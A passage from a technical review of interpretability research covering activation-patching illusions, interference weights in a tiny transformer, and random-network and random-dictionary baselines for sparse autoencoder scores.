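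They support this with the tiny network. Removing the disconnected part of the third coordinate leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this check, even the coordinate that carries the information would count as an illusion.

That result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, the output is 5 and the third coordinate passes. Working through the patch directly shows that rescaling removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the problem worse. However, the mixed direction now passes too, because without its disconnected part it points the same way as what remains of the third coordinate. The check therefore can't separate the two cases in this network, with or without rescaling.

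Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, since rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with residual stream activations, which belong to separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also question the result in GPT-2. The MLP direction produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Comparable patches in their own work on another model succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same signal. A component that removes half the difference may not change the prediction alone, but three such components together would.

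The disagreement is partly about how to interpret a successful patch, which shows that the direction can control the output. To show that the model normally uses the direction, researchers also need evidence that it matters without intervention, and patching the whole MLP layer suggests that this direction doesn't.

Merullo and colleagues applied the same measures to the directions they found in the S-inhibition heads. Patching these directions between paired sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference and produced the wrong name 35% of the time. They compare these results with the −8% and 0% for the whole MLP layer. The misleading direction's 46.7% and 4.2% are a stricter comparison, and the results exceed those too. Merullo and colleagues chose their directions mainly by composition score, not by searching for whatever changed the output, so there was less opportunity for this kind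 of illusion.

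## Which virtual weights matter to the model's loss

Freezing a head shows whether a model depends on it, but not which of the head's many connections the model uses. A virtual weight can be large without improving the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic looked for such weights by writing out every virtual weight of a very small transformer and measuring how much individual weights affect its predictions.

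### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a stream with two dimensions has to carry three features, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is in French". The model writes each feature along its own direction, and a later component reads each one along the same direction. If the directions are as far apart as possible, they are 120 degrees from each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The virtual weights between the three writers and the three readers are

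$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each reader should respond only to its own feature, so the ideal matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That matrix has three independent rows, but two dimensions allow at most two, because every entry is a dot product of vectors with two coordinates. Unless the model leaves out one of the features, some off-diagonal entries must therefore be nonzero, and these are the interference weights.

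They don't always do damage. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readers receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the result is correct. If the first two features are both active, the readers receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come through at half strength. The harm depends on how often the features occur together, which we can't tell from the weights alone.

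### The notes of 2025

Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem in 2025 while tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Turner and colleagues, many of the model's virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each one connects were never active together. The researchers suspected interference but had no further evidence.

They tried to correct for it by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features are active together. If $s$ is the activation of the writing feature, $t$ that of the reading feature and $w$ the virtual weight, the expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA) are

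$$\mathrm{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(t > 0)\, s\big]\; w, \qquad \mathrm{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t\, s]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}\; w$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(t>0)$ is 1 when the reading feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. Suppose the writing feature always has strength 1 when it is active. A weight of 0.5 between features that are both active on one token in 10,000 has an ERA of 0.00005. A weight of 0.05 between features that are both active on one token in 100 has an ERA of 0.0005, which is ten times as large.

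ERA can underrate strong negative weights. Such a weight may keep the reading feature inactive, and ERA then gives the weight a score of zero because the feature is inactive exactly when the weight is suppressing it.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in artificial networks whose correct weights are known. The simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and must then reconstruct them. Each input should affect only its own output, so any virtual weight connecting an input to a different output is interference.

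A second network has 128 features and 16 dimensions, and has to imitate a sparse matrix of known connections. The matrix has eight blocks, each about a tenth filled, which gives roughly 200 real connections among 16,384 possible ones. Many interference weights are as large as real ones, so no cut-off on size can separate them.

Olah and colleagues also trained networks twice from different random seeds. In the simpler network, the real weights were positive both times, while the interference weights of one copy were unrelated to those of the other. Retraining is a useful random baseline because it keeps the task and the architecture and changes only the initial weights and the training examples. It works less well if both copies learn the same arrangement of features, because the interference weights then match too. Olah and colleagues had to choose their settings to avoid this.

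In an informal note, researchers considered two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones, but nobody knows the ideal weights for a real language model. The second only requires removing a weight and measuring the change in loss. They asked readers to give the note no more confidence than preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

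In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second network, except that they left the compressing matrix at its random initial values. They objected that removing weights one at a time misses interactions between them, so they ranked the weights and removed all those below a cut-off together. Their own method learns the ranking by gradient descent, using a different random cut-off at each training step. It beat both ERA and TWERA, and removing some of the interference lowered the network's loss. At least in this toy network, then, interference weights increase the loss as a group as well as individually.

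### A language model written out as virtual weights

Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context window is 1,024 tokens. It has no normalisation or bias terms, so each direct connection is a fixed product of matrices. The training data was about 98 million tokens of English and code.

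Tokens, positions and logits have obvious meanings, but a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to predict the layer's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. (A sparse autoencoder instead reproduces the activation it reads.) Each of the 4,096 transcoder features reads from the stream along one direction and writes to it along another. The prediction isn't perfect, so Turner and colleagues add the remaining error back in at every token and don't attribute it to any weight.

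The rewritten model has six families of virtual weights. In the table, $W_E$ covers both tokens and positions, for a total of 5,120 possible inputs. $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ hold the features' read and write directions. The counts follow from the matrix sizes.

| Connection | Product | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | $W_U W_E$ | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | $W_{\mathrm{enc}} W_E$ | 21.0 million |
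| Feature to logit | $W_U W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through a head | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through a head | $W_{\mathrm{enc}} W_{OV} W_E$ | 83.9 million |
| Input with input, for attention | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. The rewriting lists separately all the connections that share the 256 dimensions, without adding any new ability.

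### Effectiveness and helpfulness

**Effectiveness** measures how much a weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. Let $a$ be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits at one token, and $p$ the model's output probabilities. Raising every logit equally changes nothing, so what matters is how unevenly $a$ is spread over the tokens that the model considers plausible. The variance of $a$, weighted by $p$, measures this:

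$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The result approximates the KL divergence, in nats per token, between the outputs with and without the weight, so one can compare weights from different families.

For a weight that feeds a single logit $j$, the formula reduces to

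$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the strength of the input. Suppose an input token makes up one in every 1,000 tokens. A weight of 0.5 towards a continuation with a probability of one half has an effectiveness of about 0.00003. A weight of 1 towards a continuation with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000000005. The second weight is twice as large and 62,500 times less effective.

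**Helpfulness** is the average change in loss when one removes the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helpful, and if it falls, the weight was harmful. For weights that feed a logit there is again an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j = \text{correct token})\big]$$

The first term is the effect on all the tokens that compete with $j$, and the second applies only where $j$ is the right answer. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so establishing even the sign of its overall effect takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation for weights that don't feed a logit directly, so they estimated it for samples of these weights on a billion tokens.

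### From "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model can complete by predicting "E" after "IN". Without normalisation, the logits are a sum of three parts. The direct path from the current token and its position gives the highest score to "Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, so its total is the highest.

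The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to the logit for "utions". (The direct path as a whole favours "Mrs" because it also includes the position.) In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so the second term of the helpfulness formula is always zero. The first term is always negative for a positive weight. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss whenever the weight has any effect, and no interpretation of the text could make it useful.

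This weight does very little damage, though, because the other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to make it implausible. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations.

The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the highest. Effectiveness grows with the square of the weight, so the difference in weights explains only a factor of about nine. The input is the same for all of these weights, so most of the remaining gap must come from the probability the model assigns to each continuation.

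### Large weights that help and large weights that don't

The largest weights are sometimes among the most helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the full stop used in East Asian writing and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

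For a feature that represents the ends of words in French and similar languages, the largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

One feature, which becomes active at line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code, depends little on position in the text, even though its largest positive inputs come from positions. Positions reach the feature both directly and through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.99. The remainder is roughly constant and never more than about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

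The line-break token has only a small weight to this feature. The attention heads supply the evidence that the text is code, and they supply about as much at other white space as at line breaks. Strong negative weights from the other white-space tokens keep the feature from activating on those tokens. So the weights that matter most are inhibitory, and a list of the largest positive weights would not include them.

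To see how general this is, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of sizes, but effectiveness separated them better. The least effective weights barely affected the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

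### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, removing 70% by 0.01, and removing 85% by 0.07. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among all tokens, so removing 85% loses only about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every stage. Turner and colleagues don't report results for removing weights at random, but size is the harder baseline to beat.

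The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, compared with the original model's 2.9 million parameters. Cutting the number of weights to roughly 2.9 million made the model's predictions much worse.

Effectiveness may be the wrong criterion, but measuring helpfulness directly still leaves many weights. In another random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average, and tens of percent were still reliably helpful after allowing for sampling error.

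The count of 48% needs to be compared with a random baseline. If one token never follows another, a positive weight between them must be harmful and a negative one helpful, however small the effect. Random signs would therefore make half of such weights helpful. Among the sampled weights that had any effect, about 55% were helpful, which is close to that baseline. The total effects are more informative, because the helpful weights lowered the loss 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it.

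By that measure, the useful part is more concentrated. Turner and colleagues estimate that the top 2.4% of weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the top 13.6% for 99%. The 2.4% figure corresponds to about eight million weights in the whole model, but it is based on fewer than 200 sampled weights, and a few very helpful ones could shift it considerably. It also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of removing many together.

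Some helpful weights may be by-products of crowding. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, their overlap can strengthen the right signal instead of adding noise. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, likewise find that interference in sparse autoencoders depends on how the features are used as well as on the angles between them. Turner and colleagues count only irrelevant or harmful weights as interference, so they would classify this kind of useful overlap as helpful.

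Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the choice of units. Tokens might combine into groups, such as tokens that end a word, and a few connections between groups could then replace thousands between single tokens. Another option is to divide the parameters into simple components, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does. Turner and colleagues expect interference there too, because those components also pass information through the residual stream.

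One can also train a model with few nonzero weights from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this makes circuits much easier to understand but reduces capability, and that it is hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. A replication by Drori, which Turner and colleagues cite, found that circuits extracted from such models can be small and readable without being faithful to what the model computes.

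### What follows for weight statistics

A score above its random baseline rules out an accidental orientation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the connection, because training arranges the unwanted overlaps as well as the wanted ones. In the example with three features, spreading the directions as far apart as possible makes every interference weight exactly −0.5. Olah and colleagues found that interference weights in their toy networks also became more structured during training. Such weights could differ from chance in a test against random rotations without being useful to the model.

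A method that keeps only the largest weights could also discard smaller ones that matter more. For example, the weight from "IN" to "E" matters much more than the larger one to "utions". Weight statistics don't measure how often the writer is active, whether other contributions cancel its effect, or whether the change reaches a plausible output. For the strongly aligned pairs of neurons in Wang's map of GPT-2 small, the correlated activations give some evidence of how often the writer is active, but not of the other two.

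One tiny model is enough to show that a large virtual weight can be harmful, because the "utions" example relies only on a count of which tokens follow "IN", with no transcoder or interpretation of features. The percentages are less certain. They come from a single training run whose loss was still falling when it ended, and they depend on a transcoder in which some features still respond to several unrelated things. Attention weights also required approximations, such as treating repeated uses of the same token as independent.

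Larger models differ in ways that could move the percentages in either direction. Their normalisation and later layers can both change the effect of a virtual weight. Their units may also be cleaner, with each having one main function. *I Can See Everything* (thezvi, October 2026) discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B suggests that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. But even clean neurons have to share the stream's dimensions, so unwanted virtual weights would remain between them.

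Wang's selected connections also join whole heads, and each head-to-head score combines many connections between individual features. A direct test would block each selected connection in GPT-2 small, leave the rest of both heads intact, and record the change in output and loss. Unselected pairs of heads of the same type and the same number of layers apart would serve as the control.

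## Interpretability scores on random networks and random dictionaries

Turner and colleagues used a transcoder to find features with readable meanings. Researchers more often use SAEs and score the features on how understandable or useful they are. To get a random baseline for such a score, they replace the whole model, or part of the SAE, with random weights and calculate the score again. If the score hardly changes, it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

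### Earlier checks on saliency maps and probes

A saliency map shades the pixels of an image by how much each seems to affect a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave nearly the same maps, which mostly traced edges in the image, until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Some methods still produced maps much like those for networks trained on the true labels.

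A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag. On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97% accuracy on real parts of speech. On the random tags, the linear probe's accuracy was 26 percentage points lower, but the neural network's was only 4.5 points lower. The neural network's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents them, because the network could have memorised the tags of most words.

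### What an SAE does and how researchers score it

The additive equation divides a stream vector among the components that wrote it. An SAE divides the same vector by direction, and only approximately:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ reads the stream, and the function $f$ sets most of the results to zero. Each remaining $z_j$ is the strength of one feature, and $d_j$, a column of the decoder matrix, is that feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. The usual measure of success is explained variance:

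$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

High explained variance doesn't require meaningful features. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes an SAE that explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as one model's activations. On activations from a model of the same design trained from another random seed, the SAE did worse than predicting the mean. After those activations were rotated to align with the first model's, it explained about 98% of their variance. The reconstruction evidently depended on the directions in which activations vary, and much less on finer structure.

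A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to interpret them. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in other passages. In *detection* scoring, it picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can summarise the answers. It is the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

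### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at various layers, with 64 times as many features as dimensions and 32 features active at a time. They then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE by fuzzing. Besides the trained models, they tested four variants.

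| Variant | What is random | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Architecture and initial weight sizes |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, redrawn from a normal distribution | Mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except the embedding and unembedding | The same, plus the trained embeddings |
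| Control | A new random vector for every occurrence of every token | All trained weights after the embedding |

Redrawing a matrix preserves its overall size but not its singular values, so this baseline preserves less than Wang's random rotations do. Even so, the re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, probably because weights grow or shrink during training and redrawing keeps their trained size.

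In Pythia-6.9B, the ROC curves of the trained model and its three randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Explained variance also differed less between trained and random models than between either and the control. In Pythia-70M, the randomised models scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but this gap narrowed as the models grew. The Pythia-70M result agrees with a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

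The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, or changed the number of features. In Pythia-1B, an SAE with only twice as many features as dimensions, and four features active at a time, explained much less variance than the standard SAE but had a similar interpretability score.

The features themselves did differ. To measure how abstract a feature is, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens:

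$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$$

where $\pi_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, among its strongest examples. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, the average entropy rose with depth. In the randomised models it stayed low, which means that their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens even in late layers.

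Features in the control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. One control feature had an entropy of 0.56, but its explanation predicted its activity no better than guessing. A feature in layer 20 of the trained 6.9B model, which responds to the beginnings of surnames, had an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. In the randomised models, scores tended to fall as entropy rose. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high scores, and these features can't be seen in the average scores.

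### Why a random network has interpretable features

Text has structure before any network processes it. A random network still gives every occurrence of a token the same embedding, and the residual stream carries that vector forward while random layers add others to it. An SAE can therefore learn a direction for the token, and a language model can easily explain a feature that responds to one word.

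In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, a feature in layer 12 responded to "trainers". Its strongest activations included uses of the word for tennis coaches, simulators for practising tasks, and running shoes. The feature is easy to recognise, but it responds to the word's spelling regardless of its meaning.

Heap and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are directions, most entries of $z$ are zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

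$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE that could find those features in the input may also find them in the output.

Random nonlinear layers may also create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer MLP and found that SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely for Gaussian inputs as for inputs made of sparse features. They leave open which explanation matters more in language models. The control kept the trained layers and removed only the fixed link between a token and its vector, and its interpretability scores fell to chance. This suggests that high scores, at least, require each token to have a consistent vector.

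### Looking for features that are known to exist

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations whose true components they knew. They made each activation by adding about 20 directions, with varying strengths, from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. To match the data, they gave the SAEs 3,200 features, with 20 active at a time.

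When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For instance, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature. A direction's closest match in a random dictionary of this size would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.34. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

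In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other designs recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well without the rest. A researcher who saw only the explained variance would not know that most of the dictionary was wrong.

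### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, both normally and under each of three restrictions. The *frozen decoder* keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, so training can change only which inputs activate the feature and how strongly. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at least 0.8. The *frozen encoder* fixes the random directions used to compute feature activations from the stream, but training can still change the thresholds and the decoder.

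The SAEs were compared on reconstruction, interpretability and two practical tests. Sparse probing finds the feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession, and measures how well it classifies new ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps some feature values between two subjects. Replacing Paris's country with Tokyo's, for example, should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of Parisians. The editing score averages how often the intended facts change and how often other facts stay the same.

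These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features, averaged over three seeds, with the starting distribution that worked best overall for each baseline:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
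| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, measured as accuracy at detecting active passages, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

A high probing score partly reflects selection. Each dictionary here has 73,728 features, and the score comes from whichever one fits the concept best, so a few random features will fit fairly well by chance.

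No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The frozen decoder comes closest on one-feature probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing. Across all models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

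The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Training can still determine 36% of the squared length of a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. The direction can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a cosine of 0.6 is almost 29 standard deviations above the average for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues prove that such a decoder is very unlikely to reach a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but a weaker match may be enough for these tests. Raising the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which leaves about 10% of the squared length trainable, lowered explained variance to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

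The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline, and the trained SAE scores higher than it on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would make none of the intended changes but preserve everything else. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, and the frozen decoder 0.05 above it. In layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so we can't learn anything about the dictionaries from how close those scores are. In Llama-3-8B, one type of frozen-decoder SAE explained no variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained one.

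Even the frozen decoder contains some information about real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance. When they spread the directions evenly over the whole space instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

### How precise the scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated several of these tests five times on a single SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. On one-feature probing, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the frozen decoder scores 0.029 lower than the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which makes their comparison more reliable, but a version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five would be better because it can detect differences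 of 0.004.

Chanin also checked the scores against artificial data with known features. Sparse probing scores tracked the SAEs' true quality reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the dictionaries covered at least partly. On a different test, which measures how well an SAE removes a spurious association, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Probing can therefore be useful for comparing trained SAEs, even though a random dictionary achieves most of their score.

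### Features that recur from one training run to the next

The strongest defence of SAEs is a measure on which trained and random models clearly differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. In 768 dimensions, 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, so chance matches are practically impossible even among 16,384 features.

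About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automated interpretability scores could still be high on the random network, as Heap and colleagues had also found.

This also limits how far the soft-frozen result can explain ordinary SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that directions stay near their random starting points early in training, and suggested that SAEs may succeed with only small adjustments. But if two directions each keep a cosine of 0.8 with independent starting points, their learned parts can contribute at most about 0.36 to the cosine between them. The stable features in GPT-2 must have moved much further from their starting points. The two studies used different models and mostly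 different SAE designs, so Gemma-2-2B might behave differently.

Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although unstable features are active a little under half as often as stable ones. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

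Unstable features occupy similar subspaces in different runs, so they may not be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional subspace. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but each feature they learned in the shared subspace recurred in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs found the right plane but divided it differently each time. In GPT-2, the subspaces are much larger, with an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the stream, so two unrelated ones would also overlap substantially. A comparison with random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the overlap is specific to the features.

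The small dictionary may partly explain why recurrence collapses in the random GPT-2. If a random network's features mostly follow single tokens, 16,384 features can't cover a vocabulary of about 50,000, and different runs may end up with features for different tokens. Repeating the test with a larger dictionary would test whether recurrence depends on learned structure.

### What a failed check shows

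A score that is equally high for a trained and a random model can't be evidence that training produced the features. But the two models may still be very different. The trained Pythia models predict text well, while the random ones predict it so badly that Heap and colleagues could not meaningfully measure how well an SAE preserves their predictions. Training must therefore have put structure into the weights that the interpretability score doesn't detect.

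The same reasoning applies to a random dictionary. An SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE, so the trained SAE's score doesn't depend much on learned directions. This doesn't show that the trained directions are arbitrary, and both Heap's and Korznikov's teams present their results as criticism of the scores, not of SAEs as such. Other measurements do distinguish trained models from untrained ones. For example, the overlaps Wang measured between heads were at chance level in untrained models and far from it after training. For an SAE feature, evidence of learning has to come from something a random network doesn't reproduce, such as an accurate explanation that covers many different tokens.
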